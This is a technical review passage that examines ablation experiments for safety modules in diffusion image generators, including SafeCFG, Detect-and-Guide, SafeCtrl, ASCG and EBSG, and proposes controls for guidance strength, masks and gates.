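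The 2 in the harmful target, which Pan and colleagues always use, is also a strength setting, fixed at training time. If k replaces the 2, the target becomes ε(z, ∅) + k · (ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)). Harmful prompts then get ordinary guidance at k = 0, no guidance at k = 1, and reversed guidance at k = 2. Guidance depends only on the product w · (k − 1) for harmful prompts and only on w for harmless ones. Varying k would therefore change the strength of the safety intervention without affecting images from harmless prompts, at least with a perfect redirector.

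### The sweep from 0 to 9

Pan and colleagues vary w only at sampling time, keeping the trained redirector fixed. The table gives their results on Stable Diffusion v1.4. The nudity and violence columns show the share of pictures from harmful prompts that a classifier flags, and FID compares pictures from harmless captions with real photographs.

| Scale w | Nudity, ordinary | Nudity, SafeCFG | Violence, ordinary | Violence, SafeCFG | FID, ordinary | FID, SafeCFG |
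|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 11% | 39% | 39% | 30.34 | 30.34 |
| 1.5 | 31% | 11% | 43% | 31% | 9.31 | 9.41 |
| 3.0 | 53% | 6% | 44% | 24% | 9.80 | 9.88 |
| 4.5 | 51% | 7% | 43% | 20% | 11.37 | 11.72 |
| 6.0 | 56% | 5% | 44% | 19% | 12.89 | 13.30 |
| 7.5 | 61% | 4% | 45% | 14% | 14.16 | 14.60 |
| 9.0 | 60% | 4% | 45% | 12% | 15.48 | 15.66 |

The two methods must give the same results at w = 0, because the scale multiplies the only term that contains the redirector, but that row is still useful as an unguided baseline. At w = 7.5, the gap in nudity between the methods is 57 points. Most of it comes from ordinary guidance, which adds 50 points to the baseline, while SafeCFG removes only 7. For violence, most of the gap comes from SafeCFG, which removes 25 points from the baseline, while ordinary guidance adds 6.

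We can also use the w = 0 row to predict how a much simpler module would perform if it only recognised harmful prompts and turned guidance off for them. It would score about 11% on nudity and 39% on violence at any guidance scale. So a good detector of harmful prompts is enough to get most of SafeCFG's advantage on nudity, but its advantage on violence depends on reversing the guidance.

Within each row of the table, the two methods differ only in the replacement for the empty prompt, so comparing them isolates the effect of the redirector as a whole. The redirector suppresses harmful content at every scale above zero and hardly changes FID. Comparing rows is less informative, because w sets the strength of both ordinary guidance and the safety intervention. The sweep can't show how much safety strength the module needs, or which part of its training produced the effect.

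The results at low scales also suggest that the redirector does not fully reach its target. With a perfect redirector, w = 1 would give exactly the unconditional prediction, and the harmful prompt would have no influence. At w = 1.5, the violence rate is still 31%. Harmless pictures flagged by the classifier may account for some of that rate, but not most of it, because the rate falls to 12% at w = 9. Pan and colleagues also take some of their harmful training prompts from I2P, which they test on, so the redirector may have trained on some of the test prompts.

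### What the supplement tests

The supplement contains one ablation, and it concerns a different model. Pan and colleagues also use the redirector to fine-tune the diffusion model itself, without labels. They measure the distance d between R(c) and the embedding of the empty prompt, which is around 0.9 for harmless prompts and mostly 1.1 to 1.5 for harmful ones. Below a threshold d₀, the fine-tuned model learns to match the original. Above it, the training target is

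ε(z, ∅) + η · exp(d²/d₀²) · (ε(z, c) − ε(z, R(c)))

Here η is a training-time strength, although Pan and colleagues use the same letter for the sampling scale w. The ablation varies η and the number of training steps, with these results on Stable Diffusion v1.4:

| η | Nudity, 1,000 steps | FID, 1,000 steps | Nudity, 2,000 steps | FID, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 17.46 | 26% | 22.49 |
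| 3 | 25% | 18.95 | 16% | 25.00 |
| 5 | 9% | 19.16 | 7% | 24.11 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that increasing either η or the number of steps makes the model safer and its pictures worse. They ran every combination, so the two effects can be compared. At 1,000 steps, raising η from 1 to 5 cuts nudity by 33 points and worsens FID by 1.7. Doubling the steps at η = 1 cuts nudity by 16 points and worsens FID by 5.0. The effects overlap, since doubling the steps with η at 5 cuts nudity by only 2 more points. Neither change does much for violence, which stays between 31% and 37% in all six runs.

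None of this tests the individual parts of SafeCFG. Without the harmful term in the loss, the redirector would learn to imitate the empty prompt and SafeCFG would become ordinary guidance, so that ablation needs no experiment. It would be informative to remove the harmless term, because nothing would then stop the redirector from reversing guidance on harmless prompts too.

The learned rewriting also lacks a control. One option is to replace the empty prompt with a fixed negative prompt, which requires no training. The nearest evidence is a comparison with Safe Latent Diffusion, which also relies on a single fixed text. At its Max preset, 6% of its images were flagged for nudity and 14% for violence, close to SafeCFG's 4% and 14%, but its FID was 21.03. The two methods differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether learning the rewriting helps. A better control would apply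 the fixed negative prompt only where d exceeds the threshold. This would keep the redirector's ability to recognise harmful prompts and replace only the direction it computes.

The exponential weight in the fine-tuned model is also untested. If d₀ were 1.0, the weight would be 3.4 for a prompt at distance 1.1 and 9.5 for one at 1.5. Pan and colleagues credit this adjustment for the model's better pictures, but their evidence is a comparison with ESD, an older fine-tuning method that differs in more than the weight. Sweeping η doesn't isolate the effect of the exponential, because η scales all the weights together. A matched control would replace the exponential weight with a constant equal to its average over the training prompts above the threshold.

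### Changing only the guidance used in training

SafeCFG needs a sampler that makes a second prediction at each step, which some of the fastest image models don't do. Their developers train a student model to produce, in one to four steps, a picture similar to a slower teacher model's. Often the student learns to imitate the teacher's guided output directly, which fixes the guidance in its weights and leaves the operator no scale to adjust.

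In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) examined how well concept erasure works on such students. Erasure fine-tunes a model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, here nudity. They used FLUX Dev, which takes 50 steps, and FLUX SCFM, a four-step student that they trained from it. Both models take the guidance scale as an input to the network, so an experimenter can set one value during erasure and another during sampling.

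Many erasure methods use a loss that ESD introduced. These newer models predict a velocity v, the direction between picture and noise, and the edited model's prediction for the concept should match

v(z, ∅) − η · (v(z, c) − v(z, ∅))

where both predictions come from a frozen copy of the model. The difference in the bracket is the concept direction. Ziv and Sharif found that guidance lengthens it considerably. On FLUX Dev, raising the scale from 1 to 3.5 made it 3.6 times as long. In two other few-step models the direction was also long and pointed elsewhere than in a full-step model of the same family, and they suspected that this was spoiling erasure. An obvious remedy was to run the erasure with guidance set to 1.

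They tested this with EraseAnything, an erasure method designed for this type of model. They changed only the guidance used in training and sampled every model at its usual guidance scale, 3.5 for FLUX Dev and 5 for FLUX SCFM. The test used five pictures for each of 1,000 explicit prompts. Quality was measured with HPSv2, a score from a model trained on human preferences between pictures.

| Model | Guidance during erasure | Unsafe rate, NudeNet | Unsafe rate, second classifier | Quality |
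|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX Dev | no erasure | 25.6% | 61.1% | 0.2938 |
| FLUX Dev | 3.5 (default) | 8.2% | 45.5% | 0.2936 |
| FLUX Dev | 1 | 13.8% | 51.5% | 0.2943 |
| FLUX SCFM | no erasure | 32.8% | 70.7% | 0.2781 |
| FLUX SCFM | 5 (default) | 16.3% | 56.1% | 0.2787 |
| FLUX SCFM | 1 | 26.3% | 68.0% | 0.2788 |

The remedy, training at a guidance scale of 1, weakened erasure and brought no real gain in quality. Measured by NudeNet counts, it kept about two thirds of the default's effect on FLUX Dev and about two fifths on FLUX SCFM. Even if the five pictures from each prompt count as one observation, the differences from the default are 4 and 5.5 standard errors, respectively. Ziv and Sharif report no results from repeated training runs, so the variation between training seeds is unknown.

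This design can show the effect of training guidance, which SafeCFG's sweep can't, because sampling is the same in both runs and only the weights differ. But the default training guidance equals the sampling guidance, so the run trained at 1 had both weaker guidance and a mismatch between training and sampling. Either could explain its result. Sampling both trained versions at 1 as well would complete a two-by-two design. If the version trained at 1 did better than the default version in those runs, the mismatch would be the cause.

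The other explanation is the total amount of intervention. At the start of training, the distance between the model's prediction and its target is η + 1 times the length of the concept direction. Setting guidance to 1 on FLUX Dev shortens that direction and so cuts the distance to less than a third. A matched control would restore the distance by raising η, for example from 1 to about 6.2. Without that control, the result shows that lowering guidance alone is a bad idea, but not that a long concept direction is harmless.

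### The number of sampling steps

The number of sampling steps can change the effect of other sampling-time settings. Safe Latent Diffusion's Medium preset waits ten steps before it intervenes, and SP-Guard needs ten steps to compute its risk score, so neither would act on a four-step model. Choi and Yoon (2026) explain in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* that methods that add a small correction at each step rely on the corrections accumulating. With few steps, each correction is either too weak to remove the content or strong enough to damage the picture. In their one-dimensional toy example, guidance brings most samples into the safe region with 20 steps but fails to redirect them reliably with two.

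Using fewer sampling steps can also weaken an erasure that is already in the weights. Ziv and Sharif cut FLUX Dev from 50 steps to 16 after erasure with EraseAnything, and the share of prompts with at least one unsafe picture among five rose from 25.5% to 30.8%. For SD3.5 Large with ESD, the share rose from 26.5% to 28.5% when they cut the steps from 28 to 16, a difference within sampling error.

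This complicates the comparison between teacher and student. After erasure with EraseAnything, the student, FLUX SCFM, has about twice the unsafe rate of the teacher, FLUX Dev (16.3% against 8.2%). But the two models differ in weights, step count and sampling guidance, and the student was already less safe before erasure.

### Which timesteps the training uses

Developers also choose which noise levels a module trains on. In *GRACE*, Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026) add small adapters to Stable Diffusion v1.5 and train them only on timesteps 400 to 800 out of 1,000, where higher numbers mean more noise. They reason that noisier images carry too little meaning and cleaner ones leave little room to change it.

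That is plausible, but Gong and colleagues never vary the range of training timesteps. Their ablations replace the method for finding sensitive directions, remove a loss term or the gate, move the adapters and change several numerical settings. One experiment varies the timestep at which the adapters switch on during sampling. Switching them on earlier removed the concept more thoroughly but did more damage to related concepts. The training range and the switch-on point may well interact, because the adapters can stay active until the end of sampling. With 50 evenly spaced sampling steps, about 20 fall below timestep 400, at noise levels that the training left out.

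Isolating the effect of the range would require training separate versions on 0 to 400, 400 to 800, 800 to 1,000 and the full schedule, with the same number of updates and the same gate. The test would also need hard prompts, because all four versions in GRACE's main ablation had a nudity rate of 0%, so that ablation could only show differences in how well they preserved other content. An attack that searches for adversarial embeddings still produced nudity in 41.5% of cases with the full system, so testing with it could reveal differences in nudity rates.

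The closest published test is Ziv and Sharif's ablation of their erasure method, DICE. DICE makes each training input by mixing a finished picture with noise, at a level drawn evenly from the whole range. In the ablation, they instead took inputs from the model's own sampling run, which in a few-step model lie mostly at high noise. On FLUX SCFM the unsafe rate fell from 5.3% to 1.3%, but quality dropped from 0.277 to 0.265, a far larger loss than DICE itself had caused. SD3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern with a smaller gain in safety. On FLUX Schnell, another few-step model, quality also fell, but the unsafe rate rose from 4.6% to 8.0%. The ablation changed both the noise levels and the way the inputs were made. Keeping DICE's mixing but drawing the noise levels from the few-step schedule would separate the two effects.

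## Where to intervene: masks in Detect-and-Guide and SafeCtrl

A module that acts at a suitable strength and at suitable noise levels can still spoil a picture by changing harmless parts of it. Developers add masks to prevent this. SP-Guard's mask covers a tenth of the values, whatever the picture shows. Two other methods from 2025, Detect-and-Guide and SafeCtrl, learn to recognise the harmful region from a few annotated pictures. SafeCtrl also tests the same trained module with and without its mask, a comparison that SP-Guard lacks.

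### How Detect-and-Guide finds the region

In Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers, the weights that link a prompt token to each region of the image form a map of where that token influences the picture. *Detect-and-Guide* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) computes an extra map for a phrase the user did not type, "nude person". At each step, it compares the network's image features with an embedding of that phrase and treats strong matches as likely nudity. Because the map depends on the image being generated, it can reveal nudity that the prompt never mentions.

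The ordinary embedding of "nude person" gives poor cross-attention maps. In one example, the map highlighted much of the background, a known problem called cross-attention leakage. It also highlighted a cat, which Li and colleagues attribute to the meaning of "nude" being broad enough to include an animal without clothes. They therefore freeze the diffusion model and train only the embedding, using five pictures with nudity and three harmless ones. A segmentation tool marks the exposed skin in the unsafe pictures, excluding hair and faces, and the harmless pictures get an empty mask.

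For a cell with map value a and label y, which is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside, the training loss is a cross-entropy:

cell loss = −y · log a − (1 − y) · log(1 − a)

Li and colleagues describe a background-leakage loss and a negative-sample loss, but their printed objective combines the two in this one formula. Background leakage concerns the cells outside the outline in an unsafe picture. A cell there with a map value of 0.6 has a loss of 0.92, and lowering the value to 0.05 reduces the loss to 0.05. The negative samples are the harmless pictures, where every cell has the label 0. If the map highlights a cat in one of them, that counts as an error, so training moves the embedding away from "unclothed" in general and towards unclothed people. Every training batch pairs an unsafe picture with a harmless one. Li and colleagues show maps from before and after this training, but they don't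 test either kind of example without the other.

### Strength from area and from map values

Detect-and-Guide, like Safe Latent Diffusion, puts its safety term inside the bracket that ω multiplies. The term acts on cells where the map is at least 0.01 and the harmful direction has its largest values, as selected by SEGA's rule. Two rules then set the term's strength from the map.

The area rule joins neighbouring cells with map values of at least 0.5 into regions, and gives each region a strength of 5 times its share of the picture. A figure that fills 40% of the picture gets 2.0, and one that fills 4% gets 0.2. Li and colleagues introduced this rule after noticing that three marble sculptures of different sizes needed different strengths. The rule also has a gate that sets the strength to zero when cells with map values above 0.01 cover at least 80% of the picture, as they often do in early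 steps, before any object has formed.

The magnitude rule multiplies the result by a factor that should run from 1 to 5 as the map value a rises. The printed formula is max(a/0.01, 5), which never falls below 5 and reaches 100 at a = 1. With "min" instead of "max", the factor is 3 at a = 0.03 and stays at 5 from a = 0.05 upwards. If that is the intended rule, it barely distinguishes a faint detection from a confident one.

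### Removing the two rules

Li and colleagues tested Detect-and-Guide on 931 sexual prompts from I2P, generating four pictures for each. NudeNet found 1,070 exposed body parts in the unprotected model's pictures and 86 in those made with Detect-and-Guide. In the paper's supplement, they removed each strength rule in turn and also built the method on SLD-strong instead of SEGA. The table gives the share of detections that each version removed and two measures on 1,000 harmless captions. VQAScore measures how readily a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows the caption, and FID measures the distance from the unprotected model's pictures.

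| Version | Detections removed | VQAScore | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 0% | 0.70 | 0 |
| SLD-strong | 81% | 0.64 | 41.14 |
| Detect-and-Guide on SLD-strong | 98% | 0.72 | 28.04 |
| SEGA | 86% | 0.70 | 33.47 |
| Detect-and-Guide on SEGA | 92% | 0.72 | 23.68 |
| The same without the area rule | 97% | 0.68 | 38.62 |
| The same without the magnitude rule | 54% | 0.73 | 15.94 |

Without the magnitude rule, the method removes much less nudity and disturbs harmless pictures less, while dropping the area rule increases both effects. Simply weakening or strengthening the correction would produce the same pattern. If dropping the magnitude rule means using a factor of 1 everywhere, most detected cells lose four fifths of their correction. Li and colleagues don't state which strength replaced the area rule, but most constants would strengthen the correction on small figures. Dropping the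 area rule also removes its gate, so guidance can start while the map still covers nearly the whole picture, and that alone could raise FID.

The area rule may do more than weaken the correction. The version built on SLD-strong keeps the rule and removes 98% of detections at an FID of 28.04, while the SEGA version without the rule removes 97% at an FID of 38.62. But the underlying guidance also differs between the two. A matched control would keep the gate and replace the area rule with a constant that leaves the average correction unchanged.

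None of these versions removes only the mask. Adding Detect-and-Guide to SEGA improves both safety and preservation, but it changes the mask, the strength and the warm-up, which drops from ten steps to five. Both strength rules use the same map and assign no strength outside the detected cells. To test the mask alone, an experimenter would first have to reduce the map to one strength per picture, then compare applying that strength inside the mask with applying it everywhere.

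Detect-and-Guide removes 94% of the female-chest detections on I2P but only 65% of the male-chest ones. On the adversarial Ring-A-Bell prompts, the figures are 92% and 38%. The mask is probably not the main reason for this gap. SEGA, which has no trained embedding, removes even fewer male-chest detections, at 44% on I2P and 6% on Ring-A-Bell. The cause is therefore more likely to be something the two methods share, such as the text that defines the harmful direction, than a failure of Detect-and-Guide's trained embedding to detect men.

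### SafeCtrl with and without its mask

*SafeCtrl* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) separates detection from suppression more cleanly. It adds two small trained blocks alongside the attention layers of Stable Diffusion v2.1 and leaves the model itself unchanged. The detection block learns its own tokens for unsafe concepts from annotated pictures and compares them with the image features to produce a map. It then combines this map with the picture's self-attention, which spreads high scores to related cells. To reduce flicker between steps, it sets the mask M̄ to 0.3 times the previous mask plus 0.7 times the current map.

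The suppression block computes an alternative output for each attention layer. Zhang and colleagues train it with Direct Preference Optimization on pairs of pictures, one safe and one unsafe. The training rewards the module for denoising the safe picture better, and the unsafe one worse, than a frozen reference model does. It uses no masks. Only during sampling does the module blend the ordinary output Z with the alternative Z′:

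new output = (1 − M̄) ⊙ Z + M̄ ⊙ Z′

If Z is 0.8 and Z′ is 0.2 in a cell, a mask value of 0.9 gives 0.26 and a mask value of 0.05 gives 0.77. Without the mask, every such cell gets 0.2.

This is a clean test because both versions use the same trained weights. Training applied suppression to whole images, so the unmasked version is, if anything, closer to the training setup. The results below are for I2P prompts.

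| Version | NudeNet detections | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 586 | – | 31.65 |
| SafeCtrl without the mask | 48 | 20.69 | 30.53 |
| SafeCtrl with the mask | 55 | 12.14 | 31.54 |

The unmasked version removes 92% of the detections and the masked version 91%. If detections were independent, the difference of 7 detections would have a standard error of about 10, so this test does not show a difference in safety. The mask does make a large difference to preservation. Removing it raises FID by 8.55 and increases the loss in CLIPScore relative to the unprotected model from 0.11 to 1.12.

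If the ablation had reported only detections, the mask would therefore have seemed worth removing. This is likely for any mask that can only reduce the intervention, because it has little chance of improving safety and can harm it by missing a region. Its benefits have to appear in preservation. Zhang and colleagues measured preservation on I2P, where most pictures contain no nudity but some change is desirable. On ordinary captions, the masked version has an FID of 15.18 and the unprotected model 14.87, but they give no result for the unmasked version.

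Detection accuracy also limits when a mask is useful. Zhang and colleagues found that their detector performs poorly in the noisy early steps and becomes stable only below about timestep 200 of 1,000, so they suppress mainly in the later steps, when much of the composition has already settled. Li and colleagues report that some unsafe pictures, probably memorised from the training data, take shape within the first five steps and resist correction afterwards. Even an accurate mask can't help with these if it is applied late.

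### A mask that also adds strength

Masking left safety about the same in SafeCtrl but improved it in *ASCG* (Kil, Park and colleagues, 2026). *ASCG* trains a classifier on partly denoised images and uses its gradient to push the image towards "safe" and away from "harmful". Grad-CAM then maps which cells contributed most to the "harmful" classification. The map's average controls a gate at each step, and applying a threshold to the map produces the mask.

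The ablation covered all four combinations of gate and mask on three sets of adversarial nudity prompts. The success rate is the percentage of pictures that a vision-language model classed as safe or only partly exposed, so higher is better. The last three columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Prompts | Neither | Gate only | Mask only | Both | Mask's effect without gate | Mask's effect with gate | Interaction |
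|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiff | 86.6 | 84.5 | 85.2 | 88.7 | −1.4 | +4.2 | +5.6 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 64.6 | 67.1 | 74.7 | 83.5 | +10.1 | +16.4 | +6.3 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 53.1 | 52.5 | 55.5 | 59.0 | +2.4 | +6.5 | +4.1 |

On all three test sets, the mask helps more when the gate is present, which fits the claim of Kil, Park and colleagues that the two parts reinforce each other. But the evidence is thin, because the published rates are consistent with test sets of only 142 pictures for UnlearnDiff and 79 for Ring-A-Bell. If we treat the four versions as independent, the mask's extra benefit with the gate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points on UnlearnDiff and 10 on Ring-A-Bell. On MMA-Diffusion, the standard error would be about 3 points if that set has 1,000 pictures.

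The mask probably improves safety because of how it weights the gradient. With the mask on, the method applies one weight inside the harmful region and a smaller one outside, whereas the unmasked version uses the plain gradient everywhere. If the inner weight is above 1, the mask strengthens the correction where the nudity is. A fair comparison would give the unmasked version the inner weight too. The gain also depends on what counts as success. On MMA-Diffusion, only 16.2% of pictures from the full method are classed as fully safe, compared with 17.5% when both parts are off, and the whole improvement comes from partly exposed pictures. The ablation doesn't report FID on harmless captions, the measure on which SafeCtrl's mask had its largest effect.

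Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, work with FLUX.1, a newer type of model that processes text and image tokens together. They compare each image patch with stored patches from unsafe pictures and include the similar ones in a mask. They found that unsafe content enters the picture in the first few steps and that their method, unlike SafeCtrl's detector, can already locate it then. They add noise to the masked patches during the early steps and weaken the patches' links to the prompt.

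Yang and colleagues didn't test the module without a mask, but they did test a clean-up step that keeps only the mask's main connected regions and discards stray patches. On 1,039 adversarial prompts, the share of pictures with nudity was 43.2% without the module, 19.9% with the raw mask and 9.3% with the cleaned one. CLIPScore barely changed. The clean-up also lowered the rates for blood, weapons and a cartoon character. This is surprising because, in text-to-image generation, the clean-up only removes patches from the mask, so the module erased more while covering a smaller area. Stray patches may interfere with detection in later steps, but Yang and colleagues don't test this. Either way, a mask's shape can matter separately from its size.

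### Controls for location, accuracy and total strength

Removing a mask makes the module act on harmless regions too, stops it depending on the detector, and at the same time increases the total amount of intervention. SafeCtrl's better FID could therefore come from restricting the intervention to any small region, from finding the right region, or from intervening less overall, and each explanation needs its own control.

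| Control | Held equal to the real mask | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random mask | area, shape and mask values | whether the location matters |
| Oracle mask | suppression block and strength inside the region | how much detection errors cost |
| Global intervention | total size of the change | whether concentrating the change helps |

To make a random mask, it is better to shift the real mask to another position or borrow one from a different prompt than to scatter cells at random. A real mask is usually a connected region, and the clean-up result suggests that this matters. Large masks will still overlap the true region by chance, so the experimenter should record the overlap. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar control in *Scale Where It Matters* for a method that regenerates defective parts of a picture. Their attention-based mask gave better image quality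 than either a random mask or no mask, so restricting the change to an arbitrary region was not enough in that task.

An oracle mask uses information that the module would not have in use. The experimenter generates the unprotected picture from the same starting noise, outlines the harmful region with a segmentation model, and gives the module that outline from the start. The outline can become outdated once the module starts to change the composition. On harmless pictures the outline is empty and the module does nothing, so the oracle also acts as a perfect gate. Results for harmful and harmless prompts should therefore be reported separately. *Mosaic* (2026) uses outlines from the segmentation model SAM3 in a related way, to check whether erasing a concept changes the picture mainly where the concept appears.

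The oracle is worth the trouble because standard accuracy scores are a poor substitute. Zhang and colleagues had no large annotated set of unsafe pictures, so they tested their detector on cars, faces and horses. Its outlines overlapped the true ones by 66% to 78%, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. These scores are little evidence of how well it detects nudity, and no evidence of how well it handles prompts that imply harm without naming it, for which the method in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* uses example images as well as text. Even a good score on the right concept may not predict the benefit. Yang and colleagues report a localisation accuracy of 0.99 for blood and 0.98 for nudity, yet their method removes about half of the blood and nearly four fifths of the nudity. Similarly, *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that accurately locating the parameters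 that held some injected information in language models did not predict which parameters were best to edit.

The experimenter can replace SafeCtrl's mask with a single value for the whole picture, chosen to match the mask's total strength. Suppose the mask is 0.9 on a fifth of the cells and 0.05 on the rest. Its average is 0.22, so the control would blend in 22% of the alternative output everywhere. Matching the root-mean-square change instead would require a value of 0.40 if Z and Z′ differ equally in all cells. They probably differ more in the harmful region, which would change both figures, so it is safer to run the global version at several values, such as 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and draw its trade-off curve.

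Zhang and colleagues published only one point on that curve: a value of 1, which gives 48 detections and an FID of 20.69. A slightly lower value might match the mask's 55 detections with a better FID. If that FID were close to the mask's 12.14, the mask would have no advantage over a weaker global intervention. This seems unlikely given the size of the gap, but the published comparison does not rule it out.

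None of these controls requires retraining. Five global strengths, three masks (real, random and oracle) and the unprotected model make nine versions. Running them all on the 4,703 I2P prompts and 1,000 harmless captions would produce about 51,000 pictures.

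## Which inputs and gates matter: example-based spatial guidance

SafeCtrl's ablation removed the whole mask at once, so it can't show which information helped the module find the harmful region. Kil and colleagues' Example-Based Spatial Guidance (EBSG) is easier to ablate part by part because it computes its mask from two separate inputs, harmful phrases and example images, and also has a gate. They removed each input and the gate in turn and tested every version on seven categories of harm.

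### How EBSG decides when, where and in which direction to act

The operator first writes a pack for each category of harm and divides it into families. The pack for violence has families for blood, weapon threats, physical combat and dramatic distress. Each family contains short harmful phrases, a few example images, and safe phrases to steer towards instead, such as "handshake" for "knife attack".

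The gate compares the direction towards the prompt with the direction towards the average of a few general phrases for the category, such as "violence", "weapon" and "fight". It opens for the remaining steps once the cosine between the two directions exceeds 0.35 for violence, and 0.5 or 0.6 for the other categories.

Two probes then locate the harm. For each family, the text probe reads from the attention layers how strongly each cell responds to the harmful phrases. The image probe does the same with an averaged embedding of the example images. The module rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 and turns a map value a into a mask value:

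m = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 · (a − β)))

Each cell takes the larger of the two probes' values and is assigned only to the family with the highest value in that cell. The text probe's threshold β is 0.10 in four of the seven categories. At that setting, a cell with a map value of 0 still gets a mask value of 0.27, so the mask weakens the correction in the background but does not remove it.

The safe phrases determine the direction. In a cell that belongs to a given family, the module computes

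safe prediction = guided prediction + s · M · (ε(z, safe) − ε(z, harmful))

where "safe" and "harmful" stand for the family's averaged phrases. In the example cell from the earlier sections, the guided prediction is 0.40 and the harmful prediction 0.16. If the safe phrases give 0.12, then with s = 20 and M = 0.9 the result is 0.40 + 18 × (−0.04) = −0.32. With the background value M = 0.27, it is 0.18. Where the safe and harmful phrases lead to the same prediction, perhaps because both call for a person, the correction is zero.

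### Counting the 420 pictures

Kil and colleagues tested each version on 60 prompts per category. Their safety rate is the share of pictures that a vision-language model judges safe or only partly harmful, provided they still show something relevant. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of pictures. The last version pools all the families of a category into one average.

| Version | Sexual | Violence | Self-harm | Shocking | Illegal | Harassment | Hate | All 420 | Safety rate |
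|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 41 | 22 | 26 | 9 | 19 | 15 | 15 | 147 | 35.0% |
| Full EBSG | 59 | 53 | 35 | 56 | 28 | 38 | 40 | 309 | 73.6% |
| Without the gate | 59 | 47 | 30 | 38 | 31 | 30 | 33 | 268 | 63.8% |
| Without the text probe | 58 | 52 | 30 | 53 | 19 | 24 | 40 | 276 | 65.7% |
| Without the image probe | 59 | 43 | 21 | 51 | 27 | 39 | 33 | 273 | 65.0% |
| Families pooled | 59 | 51 | 28 | 55 | 22 | 34 | 35 | 284 | 67.6% |

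The loss is 41 pictures without the gate, 36 without the image probe, 33 without the text probe and 25 without the division into families. If we treat the versions as independent samples, each of these gaps has a standard error of about 12 pictures. The losses from removing the gate or either probe are then about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance, while the loss from removing the division into families is 2.1, which is borderline. The results don't reliably rank the components by importance, because the gate and the text probe differ by only eight pictures. All versions use the same prompts, so a paired analysis would probably be more precise, but the published totals don't show how many pictures each change repaired and how many it broke.

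The evidence from single categories is much weaker. Without the gate, the rate for illegal activity rises from 46.7% to 51.7%, but this is a difference of three pictures, with a standard error of about nine percentage points, so it is no evidence that the gate helps or harms there. The table allows 28 such comparisons, of which one or two would exceed two standard errors by chance. Four do, but only one is beyond reasonable doubt. Without the gate, the count for the shocking category falls from 56 pictures to 38, a drop of 4.3 standard errors. This category accounts for 18 of the 41 pictures gained with the gate. In the other six categories together, the gain is 23 pictures out of 360, or about two standard errors.

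In the sexual category, every version of the module has 58 or 59 successes out of 60, so an ablation on these prompts alone would have found that no part matters.

Kil and colleagues say the image probe catches harm that the prompt doesn't name, especially in harassment and hate, and the text probe catches explicit wording. The counts only partly support this. Removing the image probe worsened the count by 14 pictures in self-harm, which fits their explanation. But it didn't worsen the count in harassment, which went from 38 to 39, and the effect was larger in violence (10 pictures) than in hate (7).

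Pooling the families causes a different kind of failure. Of the 25 pictures lost, 23 no longer showed anything relevant and only 2 were fully harmful. Separating the families may therefore do more to keep the picture on its subject than to remove harm.

The appendices also report changes that made little measurable difference:

- Replacing each family's harmful phrases with just the family's name gave 298 successes, and using one unedited pair of phrases per family from a language model gave 293. Both are within 1.4 standard errors of the full pack's 309.
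- Increasing the number of example images from 1 to 16 left the sexual category unchanged and raised hate from 37 successes to 39.
- When the module suppressed all seven categories at once, assigning each cell to a single family gave 307 successes, and blending the families gave 308.

Kil and colleagues tuned the guidance scale and thresholds separately for each category, with scales ranging from 7.5 for self-harm to 30 for harassment. In an appendix test that used one shared setting for all categories, the full system succeeded on 277 pictures, 32 fewer than with separate settings. Removing a probe caused a loss of about the same size. The reduced versions in the main ablation kept the settings tuned for the full system, so some of the gap between each version and the full system may come from poor tuning rather than from the missing part. Retuning every version on the same held-out prompts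 would show how much.

### The two probes overlap

Kil and colleagues describe the combined effect of the parts as "synergistic". The published numbers are enough to check this for the two probes. Setting both probes to zero makes the mask zero everywhere, so the module does nothing. The missing fourth cell of the factorial design is therefore the unprotected model, with its 147 successes.

Adding the image probe to a module with no probe gains 276 − 147 = 129 pictures. Adding it to a module that already has the text probe gains 309 − 273 = 36. The interaction is 36 − 129 = −93 pictures, or −22 percentage points. Each probe therefore adds much less when the other is present. The two together still beat either one alone, but their effects largely overlap. The leave-one-out losses of 33 and 36 pictures understate the loss from removing both probes, which is 309 − 147 = 162 pictures.

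The probe ablations can also weaken the correction overall. Each cell takes the larger of two values, so dropping a probe can lower the mask but never raise it. Removing the text probe may also remove the background value of 0.27, depending on the image probe's threshold, which would weaken the correction over much of the picture. The outcomes fit this explanation, because 26 of the 33 pictures lost without the text probe were fully harmful. A matched control would replace the text probe's map with one from another prompt in the same category, which would keep the usual mask values and break only the link between the map and the picture.

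Two other runs are missing, even from the appendices. One would apply the correction everywhere at full strength, to test whether locating the harm helps at all. The other would push away from the harmful phrases without pulling towards the safe ones, which matters because the safe examples are one of the method's main novelties.

### A removed gate is a gate that is always open

Removing EBSG's gate applies guidance to prompts that would otherwise get none, and it also changes when and for how long guidance acts on other prompts. For example, if the gate would have opened after 15 of 50 steps, removing it makes guidance act in all 50 steps instead of 35, or 43% more. The extra steps all come early, when the composition is still forming.

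On 250 harmless captions, CLIPScore is 0.265 for the unprotected model, 0.255 with the gate and 0.240 without it. This fits Kil and colleagues' explanation that the module intervenes too much without the gate. The evidence on harmful prompts is mixed. In the self-harm category, removing the gate lowered the number of fully harmful pictures from 17 to 7 and raised the number of irrelevant ones from 8 to 23, as expected from too much intervention. In the shocking category, however, it raised the number of fully harmful pictures from 2 to 21. One possible reason is that strong guidance in the early steps distorts bodies. The judge's instructions list twisted limbs and melting faces as shocking content, so the judge could count these distortions as harm.

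A better test would shuffle the gate's opening steps among prompts in the same category, keeping the distribution of starting steps and the total number of guided steps the same. If the shuffled version did as well as the original, the gate would add nothing beyond a typical delay. EBSG takes about 14 seconds per picture on the graphics card that Kil and colleagues used, so one such run over 420 prompts would take about an hour and forty minutes.

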